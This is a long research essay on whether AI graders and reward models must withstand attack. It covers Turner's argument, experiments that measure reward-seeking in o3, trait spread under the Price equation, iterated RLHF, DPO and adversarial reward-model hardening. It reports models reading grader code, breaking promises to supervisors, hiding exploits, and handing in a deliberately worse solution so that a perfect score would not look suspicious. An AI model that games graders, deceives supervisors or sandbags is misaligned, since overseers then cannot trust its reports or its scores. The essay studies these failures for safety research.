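Alex Turner argued in 2022 that designers should not build agents that aim at a grade, and that without such agents they do not need a grader that can withstand attack. He was criticizing designs in which one part of a system proposes plans, another part grades them, and the first part aims only for high grades.

Suppose the grade is a prediction of how many diamonds a plan would produce. A plan can then earn a high grade by producing diamonds or by making the prediction too high, and the proposer treats both the same. The more plans it considers, the more strongly it selects for errors. If n plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a normal distribution, the highest grade will on average be 0.85 standard deviations too high when n is 3, and 4.9 when n is a million. This reasoning supports Turner's first premise, that an agent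 which optimizes a grader's output will look for inputs that the grader grades too highly.

Turner illustrated this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him value hard work, or make him value whatever she would evaluate as hard work. At first he would behave the same either way. But if he values her evaluation, then as he gets smarter he notices that she is attracted to the gym teacher and rates his day more highly when he spends time near the gym. Eventually he might find a strange sequence of scribbles on a blackboard that would make her evaluation absurdly high.

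The second premise is that no grader will be robust enough. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that was secure against a proposer of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even for a somewhat smarter grader. Simple goals did not seem to help, since a superintelligent proposer could fool a grader of flower-planting much as it could fool a grader of human values. Turner argued that we can't rely on checking a plan being easier than devising one if the proposer knows how the checking works and designs the plan to defeat it. There is little to exploit, however, if only a few actions are possible or the grader rewards only a plan that the designers wrote out beforehand.

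The third premise is that an agent can use evaluations without wanting high ones. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't searching for the plan that would get the highest possible rating. A child who values hard work may walk away from friends discussing a video game because he expects them to distract him in class. He makes this plan so that he can work, and its high rating is a side effect. Such an agent can overrate a plan by mistake, but it has no reason to look for plans it would overrate. If it wants diamonds, for example, pursuing a plan that only seems to produce them would waste effort.

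Turner concluded that alignment does not require a grader that is right about every possible plan. This conclusion concerns what the finished agent wants. Turner explicitly exempted grades used as rewards in training, which might produce an agent that values diamonds rather than grades. The argument therefore leaves open how accurate a grader must be for training to instill the right values.

### Replies to Turner

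The main reply in the discussions that followed was that the gap between grader and designer reappears as a gap between the agent's values and the designer's. An agent that values diamonds pursues diamonds as it understands them. If its concept of a diamond includes some easily made imitation, it will think making the imitation is an excellent plan, while its designer will see it as exploiting an edge case.

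One critic imagined an agent with so many diamond factories that cutting costs by even 0.001% was worth a great deal. A new process saves energy but adds impurities, so the agent has to decide how impure a diamond can be. The pressure to save energy then pushes it toward borderline cases of what it counts as a diamond. On this view, designers have to make the agent's values robust against its planning, much as they would otherwise have to make a grader robust.

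Turner's defenders replied that an agent has no particular incentive to look for differences between its values and its designer's, while an agent that aims at grades has an incentive to study how the grader works and where it fails. Both designs therefore risk instilling the wrong aim, but the grade-seeking design adds a motive for deception. The reply is convincing where the agent can recognize the error. An agent that values diamonds will reject a plan once it realizes the diamonds would be fake, whereas one that values grades can know this and proceed anyway. More intelligence helps the first agent avoid such mistakes and the second exploit them. But it does not help the first agent if its concept of a diamond is wrong, because the agent will not recognize the result as a mistake.

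A separate dispute concerned planning. Many agents choose actions by searching for a plan that a learned value function rates highly. Some critics argued that such a search will find overrated plans whatever the agent supposedly wants. Others replied that a reflective agent also chooses what to think about. They argued that training would have reinforced thoughts such as studying geology to find diamonds, but never looking for a loophole in the agent's own concept of a diamond. The critics answered that an agent might meet new flaws after training, and that occasional rewards could sustain a habit of trying odd tricks. Which side is right depends on what training reinforces.

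The critics also saw advantages in graders. Designers who haven't decided whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires can have the grader give higher grades to plans that help them decide. They can also change a grade-seeking agent's behaviour later by changing the grader, while an agent with fixed values would need retraining.

### One choice by three agents

We can test both sides of the argument on a made-up example. An agent has to choose a plan for shortening waits at a clinic. It knows that a language model will grade its choice, and it correctly predicts the grade each plan would get.

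| Plan | Benefit to patients | Grade | Rating by an agent that values only short waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a nurse to sort urgent cases | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Start measuring the wait later | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Cut every appointment to five minutes | 1 | 4 | 8 |

An agent that aims at the grade changes how the clinic measures waits, even if it knows that no patient benefits. An agent that values the patients' benefit adds the nurse and accepts a lower grade. An agent that values short waits, perhaps because they usually went with good grades in training, cuts the appointments, even though it expects the worst grade of the three and deceives nobody.

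Turner argues that if the agents had longer to think, the grade-seeker would spend the time considering how the language model reads plans, while the other two would think about the clinic. The critics reply that this isn't enough, because the agent that values short waits chooses a bad plan without attacking anything.

The grade-seeker chose its plan for the grade, so the 9 is poor evidence of quality. The 4 is a useful warning because the agent that cut the appointments did not choose its plan with the grade in mind. A moderately accurate grader can therefore be a good check on an agent that does not aim at its grades, but checking a grade-seeker requires a grader that stays accurate when the agent deliberately searches for high grades.

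### Measuring reward-seeking

Simply observing a model in training cannot show whether it seeks reward or has the intended values, because both kinds of agent behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, designed tests to reveal reward-seeking. In these tests, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions directed at it in 39–42%. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured whether their behaviour changed accordingly.

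Merely describing the grader in the prompt would have been unreliable, because a model may not believe the description or may recognize the situation as a test. GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote its code the way users were supposed to want it. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document finetuning, which means training a model further on invented articles, memos and papers that treat a false claim as true. They used about 4,600 documents for each claim. The documents described what a party preferred but did not show AI models complying, because a model trained on such examples might have learned to comply by imitation.

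The first claims concerned neutral choices of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewarded comprehensions while users preferred loops. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the grader gap is

R(grader: comprehensions, users: loops) − R(grader: loops, users: comprehensions).

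A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The other parties were OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European Union law, included as a comparison that should matter little to a programmer. For the main results on coding style, Højmark and colleagues used the difference in log-odds, which makes comparisons fairer when a rate starts near 0% or 100%.

The experiments had to give two parties conflicting preferences, because a helpful model that learns only the grader's preference may conclude that users share it. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and began to use comprehensions.

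To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. That version's average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A similar version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which fits Redwood's impression that it had learned the hacking less thoroughly.

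### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to successive versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against the other parties. The gaps between those other parties stayed comparatively flat, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

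Another experiment tested honesty. Some documents claimed that the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others claimed the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
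|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the model's odds of breaking its promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one, so it was not dishonest in general. Its honesty depended much more on what it thought would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave similar results.

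The documents changed more than the belief they were meant to instil. Both sets lowered the early version's rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The late version stayed near its original rate when it believed the grader rewarded completion. Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that an unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party, and on some tasks the models often failed to recall what they had learned. The comparison between early and late versions is therefore stronger evidence than any single percentage.

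These tests gave the models a ready-made way to please the grader, so they measured willingness to side with it. An attacker must also be able to find errors. Højmark and colleagues collected individual cases that provide evidence of this ability. Versions of o3 searched for the grader's code or read it in up to a third of samples on the tests for reward-seeking. When the evaluation organisation METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the task's secret tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These actions resemble a deliberate attack far more than a learned habit of writing an empty answer does.

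The measure also does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for example by avoiding retraining. The second kind would have no reason to keep pleasing a grader that could no longer affect that goal.

The rise in reward-seeking may not be a general result of reinforcement learning. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, looked for the same rise in Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find it. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including their training, so this result doesn't show what caused the rise in o3. But it is a reason not to assume that every long training run produces a reward-seeker.

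### How a trait can spread without a reward for it

A grader scores only responses, so a motive can spread only through the responses it produces. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection.

Let s(x, y) measure a trait of a response, such as 1 if its reasoning mentions the grader and 0 if it does not. For one update, define

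ω(x, y) = π_new(y|x)/π_old(y|x).

The average of ω under the old policy is 1, and the trait's average under the new policy equals the old policy's average of ω·s. The change in the trait is therefore

ΔE[s] = E[ω·s] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s),

with all averages on the right taken under the old policy. A trait spreads when the responses that show it tend to become more probable. This is exact for any kind of update, as long as the new policy gives no response that was impossible under the old one.

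The equation contains no reward, so a link between the trait and the reward needs another assumption. Suppose that training moves the policy along the family of optimal penalized policies described earlier. When λ = 1/β rises by a small amount ε, ω is about 1 + ε(r − E[r]) for a single prompt, and the trait changes by about ε·Cov(r, s). For a trait that is either present or absent,

Cov(r, s) = p(1 − p) · (average reward with the trait − average reward without it),

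where p is the share of responses that have it. If 2% of responses reason about the grader and earn 0.6 on average, while the others earn 0.5, the covariance is 0.00196. The trait continues to spread for as long as its reward advantage lasts. It doesn't need to cause the extra reward, because appearing in the same responses as whatever earns it is enough.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. With four possible answers, a suggestion that is right half the time is much better than a guess, so copying it was probably a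 good way to get reward while the model was still poor at arithmetic. The changes calculated from the covariance closely matched the measured ones.

The calculation can only describe what has already happened, because ω depends on the policy after the update. Predicting a whole run requires assumptions about how the reward advantage will develop. Real updates may also depart from the simple link to reward, since changing shared parameters can alter the probability of responses the policy never sampled.

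Motives raise a further problem. The same text can come from a different motive after an update, even if its probability stays the same. The full Price equation has a second term for this,

E[ω·Δs],

where Δs is the change in the trait's value for a given response. The term is zero for traits that somebody can read off the text. Soubki and colleagues also tracked some features inside a model, but froze the layers that determined those features, which made the term zero there too. For a motive in an ordinary training run, it might be large.

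Selection cannot distinguish between motives that lead to equally rewarded responses. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training would favour about equally, and that it is not certain that any of them will arise. If several motives score equally well, which one the policy ends up with may depend on which was most common before training.

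### Varied training

Developers often try to remove bad habits by training on more varied tasks, so that a trick that works on one task fails on another. This works less well against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly infers what each grader rewards will score well under all of them. Variety may even make this ability more valuable than any fixed habit.

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical toy model to explore how a policy could come to aim at its grade. In each response, the policy either reasons about reward or uses a task-specific skill. Both approaches can reach perfect performance, and each improves faster the more the policy uses it. On a single task, the policy can come to rely mainly on reward-seeking if that approach starts out more successful and the task-specific skill improves too slowly to catch up. This can also happen without an initial advantage if reward-seeking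 improves much faster than the skill.

With many tasks, the result depends on how much an improvement on one task carries over to the others. If a fixed amount of training is divided equally among 100 tasks, a skill specific to one task gets 1% of the training, while a skill that carries over perfectly benefits from all of it. Working out what a grader rewards could be useful on nearly every task. In the model's simulations, policies that started out less inclined to seek reward needed a wider variety of tasks before reward-seeking took over. The relation was nearly a straight line on log-log axes, so reward-seeking could take over from any starting probability above zero if the variety of tasks could keep growing.

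Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several training pipelines. Even a correct description of these pressures may not establish how strong they are in a particular run. Whether varied training favours reward-seeking depends on whether thinking about the grader raises scores in most environments, and on how well that thinking transfers compared with other skills.

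There is some evidence that aiming at the grade can raise scores. Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The toy model in *Physics of RL* instead assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills. It also assumes that the model can infer what the grader rewards, that long reasoning has no downside, and that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not help a reward-seeker with the same task. The last assumption is unrealistic, as the post acknowledges, because a model that knows exactly what a grader rewards may still have to solve the problem.

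Readers of the post also objected that skills such as arithmetic carry over to many tasks, so varied training should strengthen honest general skills as well as reasoning about reward. Reasoning about reward takes effort, which may not be worthwhile if the model needs the task-specific skill anyway. Another reader pointed out that deliberate planning is separate from concern with the grader. An agent rewarded for a user's step count might plan to force the user into endless exercise because it values steps, without thinking about reward at all. This agent would not count as a reward-seeker in the toy model, although it would be just as determined to exploit the flaw in its reward. The agent that cut every appointment to five minutes raises the same problem.

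Developers may be able to influence which motive training strengthens when a model scores highly. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, aiming to strengthen obedience to instructions rather than the pursuit of reward. Puria (2026) warns in *Puria's Shortform* that the method might still strengthen reward-seeking, but confine it to situations that resemble the training environments.

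Another proposal is to remove knowledge about graders from the model. Puria would probably support removing details of particular training environments, but is wary of removing general knowledge about how training works. Puria thinks current models tend to satisfy automated graders to the letter but try harder to infer what people intend. A model that could no longer tell whether it was dealing with a grader or a person might take the literal approach with people too. Puria presents this as a possible outcome, not the most likely one.

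## Whether an evaluator that is updated during training must be robust

In almost all the experiments described so far, the evaluator stayed the same while the policy changed. Developers who train on human preferences can instead collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses, refit the reward model, and repeat this throughout training. FAR AI's researchers acknowledged in their 2023 essay that this helps, but saw a significant risk that a policy would exploit the reward model faster than people could correct it. A critic argued in the comments that this kind of training doesn't need an adversarially robust reward model, and one of FAR AI's researchers responded.

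### The case for relabelling

The critic's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If the reward model overrates responses that the policy can reach, training makes those responses more common.
2. As they become more common, more of them turn up among the responses that people label, and people mark them down.
3. Refitting on the new labels corrects the reward model's scores for the responses the policy now gives.
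4. Training only needs the reward model to be accurate on responses close to those the policy now gives.
5. Therefore poor robustness makes training use more labels, but does no other serious harm.

According to the critic, a strong enough search might always be able to fool the reward model, but each batch of labels lets developers optimize the policy a little further, and the policy is the product they want. FAR AI's researcher at first misunderstood this as a claim that enough rounds of labeling would produce a robust reward model.

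The four-response example from earlier, with β = 1, shows how the policy's exploitation of an error can bring it to people's attention within one cycle. The gibberish string begins with a probability of one in a million, so a sample of 1,000 responses from the base policy would almost certainly miss it. Training to the exact optimum raises its share to 43%. If people then label 1,000 responses from the trained policy, they see about 430 copies of the gibberish and 36 confident wrong solutions. If they judge both kinds of response correctly and the refitted reward model gives both their true scores, training to the new optimum produces the correct solution 99% of the time and raises true reward from 4.3 to 7.9.

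Smaller steps would have avoided the bad round. If no response could become more than ten times as likely between two rounds of labelling, the gibberish would need four rounds to reach 1%. A sample of 1,000 responses labelled at that point would include about ten copies. A limit on each step by itself gives little protection over a whole run, but relabelling between steps gives developers a chance to correct the error before the increases compound.

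Both sides also thought the KL penalty helps, and FAR AI's researcher called it the main reason that training on human preferences might not need adversarial robustness. A stronger penalty keeps the next policy closer to the responses that people have already labelled.

The two sides also agreed on how robust the reward model must be. FAR AI's researcher accepted that it only needs to be robust in the region around the current policy that training is likely to explore, rather than perfectly robust. The researcher thought that the reward models of the time did not meet even this standard.

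### What poor robustness might cost

The critic described poor robustness as a problem of sample efficiency, meaning how much a training run gains from each label. Efficiency already seemed adequate in 2023, when preference training was commercially popular, and it appeared to improve as models grew. FAR AI's researcher mostly accepted this description for ordinary preference training but thought the loss of efficiency could be enormous, perhaps exponential instead of linear.

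The difference depends on how much each correction generalizes to other responses. If responses vary in 20 yes-or-no features and each feature adds a fixed amount to the reward model's error, about 20 well-chosen labels could be enough to correct it. If every combination of features has its own unrelated error, there are more than a million errors to correct. The researcher pointed out that developers might as well drop the reward model in that case and let people reward the policy directly. The researcher also noted that models remain vulnerable after training on deliberately constructed attacks, and saw no reason why the accidental attacks in policy training would improve a reward model more.

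One theoretical result covers the favourable case. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a correction to a human-written reward function from comparisons between the newest policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. When a comparison contradicts the original reward, their method favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one. They prove that, in small environments where the true return is a weighted sum of known features, the total regret of a variant of the method grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In simulations built to provoke reward hacking, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But nobody has a complete list of the features that make a language model's response good, so the proof doesn't settle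 the dispute about language models.

A second objection concerned timing. FAR AI's researcher expected that teaching a policy to outperform people would take many more training steps than teaching it to follow instructions. The researcher also expected fresh human labels for all those steps to be prohibitively expensive, so developers would rely on the reward model for too long between labels. The critic doubted that so much training would be necessary, because a model that predicts many people's writing well may already have abilities beyond theirs. Training runs have since become longer, and many developers have turned to automatic checks and LLM judges, roughly as the researcher feared.

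The runs by Lyu and colleagues give some idea of how quickly labels would have to arrive. In one of them, the policy initially appealed to authority in 2.16% of its responses and was exploiting this pattern by step 50. If people had labelled 16 of the 256 responses at each step, they would have seen about 17 examples by then, even if the pattern had not spread. Labels collected every 100 steps would have come too late. The pattern was common from the start because the researchers had seeded it, but a rarer one would have to become common before it did much damage.

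The remaining objection was that even briefly rewarding bad behaviour might do lasting harm. FAR AI's researcher worried that it could train part of the policy to work against its designers' interests. Later corrections might remove this part, or only make it better at fooling the training process. The critic thought that learning an occasional exploit would have little effect on how the policy generalizes. Exploiting a reward model doesn't require a clever policy, so the failures should appear early, and companies would have a commercial reason to fix them.

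Neither side had direct evidence on this point. FAR AI's researcher did not consider it central and would still have worried about robustness if the policy restarted from scratch after every refit. They also agreed that, in ordinary preference training, the worst outcome would probably be a policy that moves from one exploit to the next and never becomes useful, but isn't dangerous.

### Rolling the policy back

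FAR AI's researcher suggested a variant of the cycle because of the worry about brief rewards. Developers save a checkpoint, train the policy on the current reward model, and have people label the results. They then refit the reward model on these labels, discard the trained policy, and train again from the checkpoint. They can do this once per checkpoint or repeat it until people approve of the result. The policy the developers keep was never rewarded for the behaviour that people caught, because only the discarded copies received those rewards.

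This would take more labels and more computation, and the researcher proposed using the extra amount to estimate the "robustness tax". If the reward model were accurate wherever training went, each checkpoint would pass at the first attempt. If a run has ten stages and each takes three attempts on average, developers need 30 stages of training and 30 rounds of labelling instead of ten of each, and the additional 20 are due to the reward model's errors. The estimate would be too low if an exploit deceived people, because they would approve the policy. It would also vary by chance, because a policy may not find the same flaw on every attempt.

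The critic asked what safety benefit this would have apart from sample efficiency. If briefly rewarded behaviour has no lasting effect once people have corrected it, the roll-back adds very little.

Rolling back also requires the reward model to be accurate along the whole path from the checkpoint, not only near the latest policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, showed that learned reward models can fail to meet this requirement. They learned reward models alongside a policy, froze them, and used them to train new policies from random starting points. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer training made the original policies better but the new ones worse, probably because almost all the comparisons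 then came from good runs, so the reward model had little information about how to get from bad running to good. In a small grid world, averaging five reward models prevented the failure.

These results support the critic's premise that a reward model can train a good policy while being accurate only on behavior close to that policy's. They also suggest that developers who roll a policy back should keep the older labels. McKinney and colleagues started from a random policy, which should be harder than returning to a recent checkpoint.

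### Experiments on repeated retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the cycle on language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied both the labels and the measure of true reward. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts from the latest policy, trained a new proxy, and trained a policy on it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

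The most reliable method kept all earlier labels and restarted the policy from its original version in every round. In the first round, true reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and fell below zero. The gap between proxy and true reward narrowed with each later round, and true reward stayed positive even at high divergences. But the improvements shrank, and for most methods they had largely levelled off after three rounds. Every method still showed some overoptimization after the fourth round. The distributions of proxy and true rewards also moved apart again at high divergences in every round, though fastest in the first.

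Fresh labels helped even without a larger dataset. One version trained each reward model on only the latest 1,000 prompts, the same number as in the first round, and still did much better than the first round. Keeping all the labels worked even better. The first result is consistent with the critic's claim that labels on the current policy's responses are especially useful, although that version had only four seeds.

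The starting point of each round mattered a great deal.

| Where the policy starts each round | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|
| Original policy | Improved each round, with the least overoptimization |
| Blend of the last round's starting and final policies | Improved on average, but badly overoptimized runs did not recover |
| Latest policy | Overoptimized again in round two; average true reward did not exceed zero in rounds three and four |

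This is some of the best available evidence for rolling back, since a policy that had overoptimized was hard to repair with better rewards. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses after prolonged training, and the result doesn't show that the policy had learned to fool the process. Changing the starting point also changed the KL penalty, which measured distance from the policy at the start of each round. The penalty was very weak in any case. At its weight of 0.0001, one point of reward offsets 10,000 nats, so the experiment tests relabelling with almost none of the help that both sides expected from the penalty.

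Wolf and colleagues also explain why the cycle may not converge. They call a reward model stable if training a policy on it, relabelling and refitting would produce the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees rapid convergence to a stable model, but only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's responses. Policy training often violates this condition, because a few extra points of reward can make a rare string common.

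*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence on how many labels are needed. Asghari, Chute and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with labels from a simulated rater based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their best method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a method that collected 200,000 from the original policy before training began. They project a thousandfold gain in label efficiency at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. The results support the critic's expectation that label efficiency would improve, though they measure average performance, not how many labels it takes to remove a particular exploit.

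Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods collapsed after some number of batches, even with frequent labels. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal, which slightly raises the probability of both responses in a pair. This changes the policy's update and not the reward model, so errors in the reward model were probably not the only cause of the collapse.

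Their algorithm could also update the policy on an exploit that the rater hasn't seen. For each labelled prompt, the basic online version samples 16 responses and sends two at random to the rater, but it always updates the policy on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. If the reward model badly overrates one of the 16, the update will use that response, while the rater has only a one-in-eight chance of seeing it. The best version instead sends the rater the pair on which 100 variants of the reward model disagree most. This should catch more of the unfamiliar responses, but it won't help with an exploit that all the variants overrate.

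*Cooper* (2025) compares a fixed and an updated reward model on mathematics. With the fixed model, rewards rose to nearly 1.0 around step 120 and accuracy on a standard test fell from 58% to below 52%. When the reward model was updated along with the policy, rewards stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. Updating prevented the collapse, but final accuracy was hardly better than in the fixed-model run before accuracy fell, so a developer who noticed the problem in time could have done almost as well by stopping that run early.

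### When the labels are wrong

In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues and by Asghari and colleagues, the simulated rater also defined true reward, so the policy could not mislead it. Human raters and AI judges offer no such guarantee. Let h(x, y) be the score that the rater would give a response. The reward model's error then has two parts:

r − u = (r − h) + (h − u).

Relabelling reduces only r − h, the reward model's error in predicting the rater's judgments. As this error shrinks, the policy more closely optimizes the rater's approval, including the rater's mistakes, h − u.

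Suppose the raters in the four-response example are convinced by the confident wrong solution and score it 9, but correctly score the gibberish 0. Refitting removes the gibberish but raises the wrong solution's score from 6 to 9. At β = 1, the new optimal policy gives that solution 57% of the time, and its true reward is 4.5, compared with 7.9 if the raters had been accurate. Further rounds with the same raters would not change these results.

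The critic accepted this limit from the start, saying people must be robust to the policy even if the reward model need not be. FAR AI's essay mentions an agent that learned to look as though it had grasped an object when it hadn't. On tasks too complex for people to judge, raters may have to answer "I don't know". FAR AI's researcher suggested that a reward model might learn to give the same answer on adversarial responses, and that developers could then resolve those cases with more elaborate oversight. This might be easier than making the reward model fully robust, but it requires the model to detect attacks, which is itself an unsolved problem.

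When the rater is an AI judge, labels are cheap enough to collect at every step, which largely resolves the objection about timing. But if the judge never changes, the policy still trains against a fixed evaluator, though less directly. For example, asking gpt-oss-120b for new labels on the stock refusals in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments would only have repeated the error.

Some recent methods use a model to look for exploits instead of just grading responses. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model reads responses from training, focusing on those the update is about to reinforce, and describes any pattern that looks like reward hacking. A judge checks later responses for these patterns so that training can penalize them. This could correct an exploit within a few batches if the models recognize it as one.

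*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) goes further by training the reward model on its own scores. The reward model scores the policy's latest responses, drops the ambiguous ones, and uses the rest as good and bad examples to update itself. If it confidently overrates an exploit, the exploit would count as a good example, and the update could strengthen the error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

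Even with accurate raters, the critic's argument applies only to evaluators that train a policy, not to those that filter a finished model's outputs, where missing a single bad output can matter.

### Direct preference optimization

The critic also suggested that direct preference optimization (DPO) should remove the robustness problem entirely. DPO, introduced in 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it a one-stage method.

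DPO follows from the optimal-policy formula, by which the reward equals β·log(π*/π0) plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. With the policy in training, π, in place of π*, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes

σ(β·log(π(y₁)/π0(y₁)) − β·log(π(y₂)/π0(y₂))).

Training adjusts π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The policy thus contains its own implicit reward model, β·log(π/π0).

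In its basic form, DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons and samples nothing from the policy during training, so the policy cannot find an exploit by chance and have an evaluator reinforce it. This removes the search that produced most of the reward hacking described so far. FAR AI's researcher suspected that the problem would become implicit instead of disappearing, because DPO starts from the same penalized objective. This could happen, for example, when people have compared two responses but nobody has judged a third.

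| Response | Base policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 40% | 72.7% | 30% |
| Rejected | 40% | 7.3% | 3% |
| Never compared | 20% | 20% | 67% |

Both trained policies make the preferred response ten times as likely as the rejected one, so with β = 1 both have a loss of 0.095. The comparisons therefore don't favor policy A over policy B, even if the third response is gibberish. Under policy B, the third response has the highest implicit reward of the three, 1.2, compared with −0.3 for the preferred response. How much probability the third response gets depends on how the network generalizes.

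The evidence Wolf and colleagues cite that trained policies overoptimize includes work by Rafailov and colleagues on direct alignment algorithms such as DPO, which do not use a separate reward model. Doing without a reward model may also waste labels. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy directly from new comparisons, their best result was somewhat better than that of the method that collected all its labels in advance, but well short of online training with a reward model.

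Developers can reduce the gaps in the data by sampling new responses from the DPO policy and having people compare them. If policy B often produces gibberish, people will soon see it and rank it low. But this brings back the cycle of training and relabelling, so the result again depends on how quickly the labels arrive and whether the policy's responses can mislead the labellers.

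## What hardening an evaluator against attack achieves in training

Relabelling corrects an evaluator's errors after a policy has found them. Developers can also look for errors in advance by attacking the evaluator, then train it on the results. If worst-case robustness is the right standard, a policy should take longer to hack the hardened evaluator in ordinary training. That would also happen if hardening merely fixed some errors that policies were likely to reach, so a longer delay alone is weak evidence for the worst-case standard. Better evidence would be that training keeps improving as resistance to attack increases.

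### Training a reward model on another policy's exploits

In Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, the attacker is a policy that earns reward when the target reward model and a second reward model disagree about a response. Let r₁ be the target's score and r₂ the second model's, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker's reward is

r₁ − λ·r₂ if r₁ > T(x), and r₁ − C otherwise.

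T(x) is the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's responses to prompt x. The constant C ensures that the second case is always worse than the first. λ is usually greater than 1 (the values tried were 8, 10 and 12).

Suppose that λ is 10 and T(x) is 0. A response with r₁ = 2 and r₂ = −1 gets a reward of 12, while one with r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 2 gets −18. Ordinary training on the target would reward the two equally, because r₁ is 2 for both. Without the threshold, a response with r₁ = −1 and r₂ = −3 would get 29, although the target already gives it a low score. In simulated experiments, removing the threshold cut the attack's success rate from 92.9% to zero, and weighting the two models equally cut it to 16.4%.

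Bukharin and colleagues then turn successful attacks into training data. They keep a response if it passes the threshold and its r₁ − λ·r₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. They pair it with an ordinary response that the target scored above average, and label the ordinary one as preferred without human annotation. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack that model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

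Resisting the attack used in hardening is weak evidence of resisting other searches, so the training results matter more. Policies trained on the hardened reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. In the simulated setting, however, peak performance rose only slightly, so a developer with a reliable measure of quality could have stopped the ordinary run at its peak and lost little. The runs were also short. The comparison policy in the simulated setting did best after about 50 steps, and even three times as many is far fewer than Olmo 3's 2,300.

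The attack found much worse responses than ordinary training did. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy on the target's score alone for three times the best number of steps. By their stricter definition, its responses counted as successful attacks on 1.3% of held-out prompts, against 100% for Adv-RM. Many of the overtrained policy's responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Hardening therefore helped ordinary training even though the attack and ordinary training mostly produced different kinds of responses. Perhaps the added pairs led the reward model to give lower scores to unfamiliar text in general. A simpler method, which adds responses randomly chosen from other prompts as bad examples, was also competitive, though its training runs were less stable.

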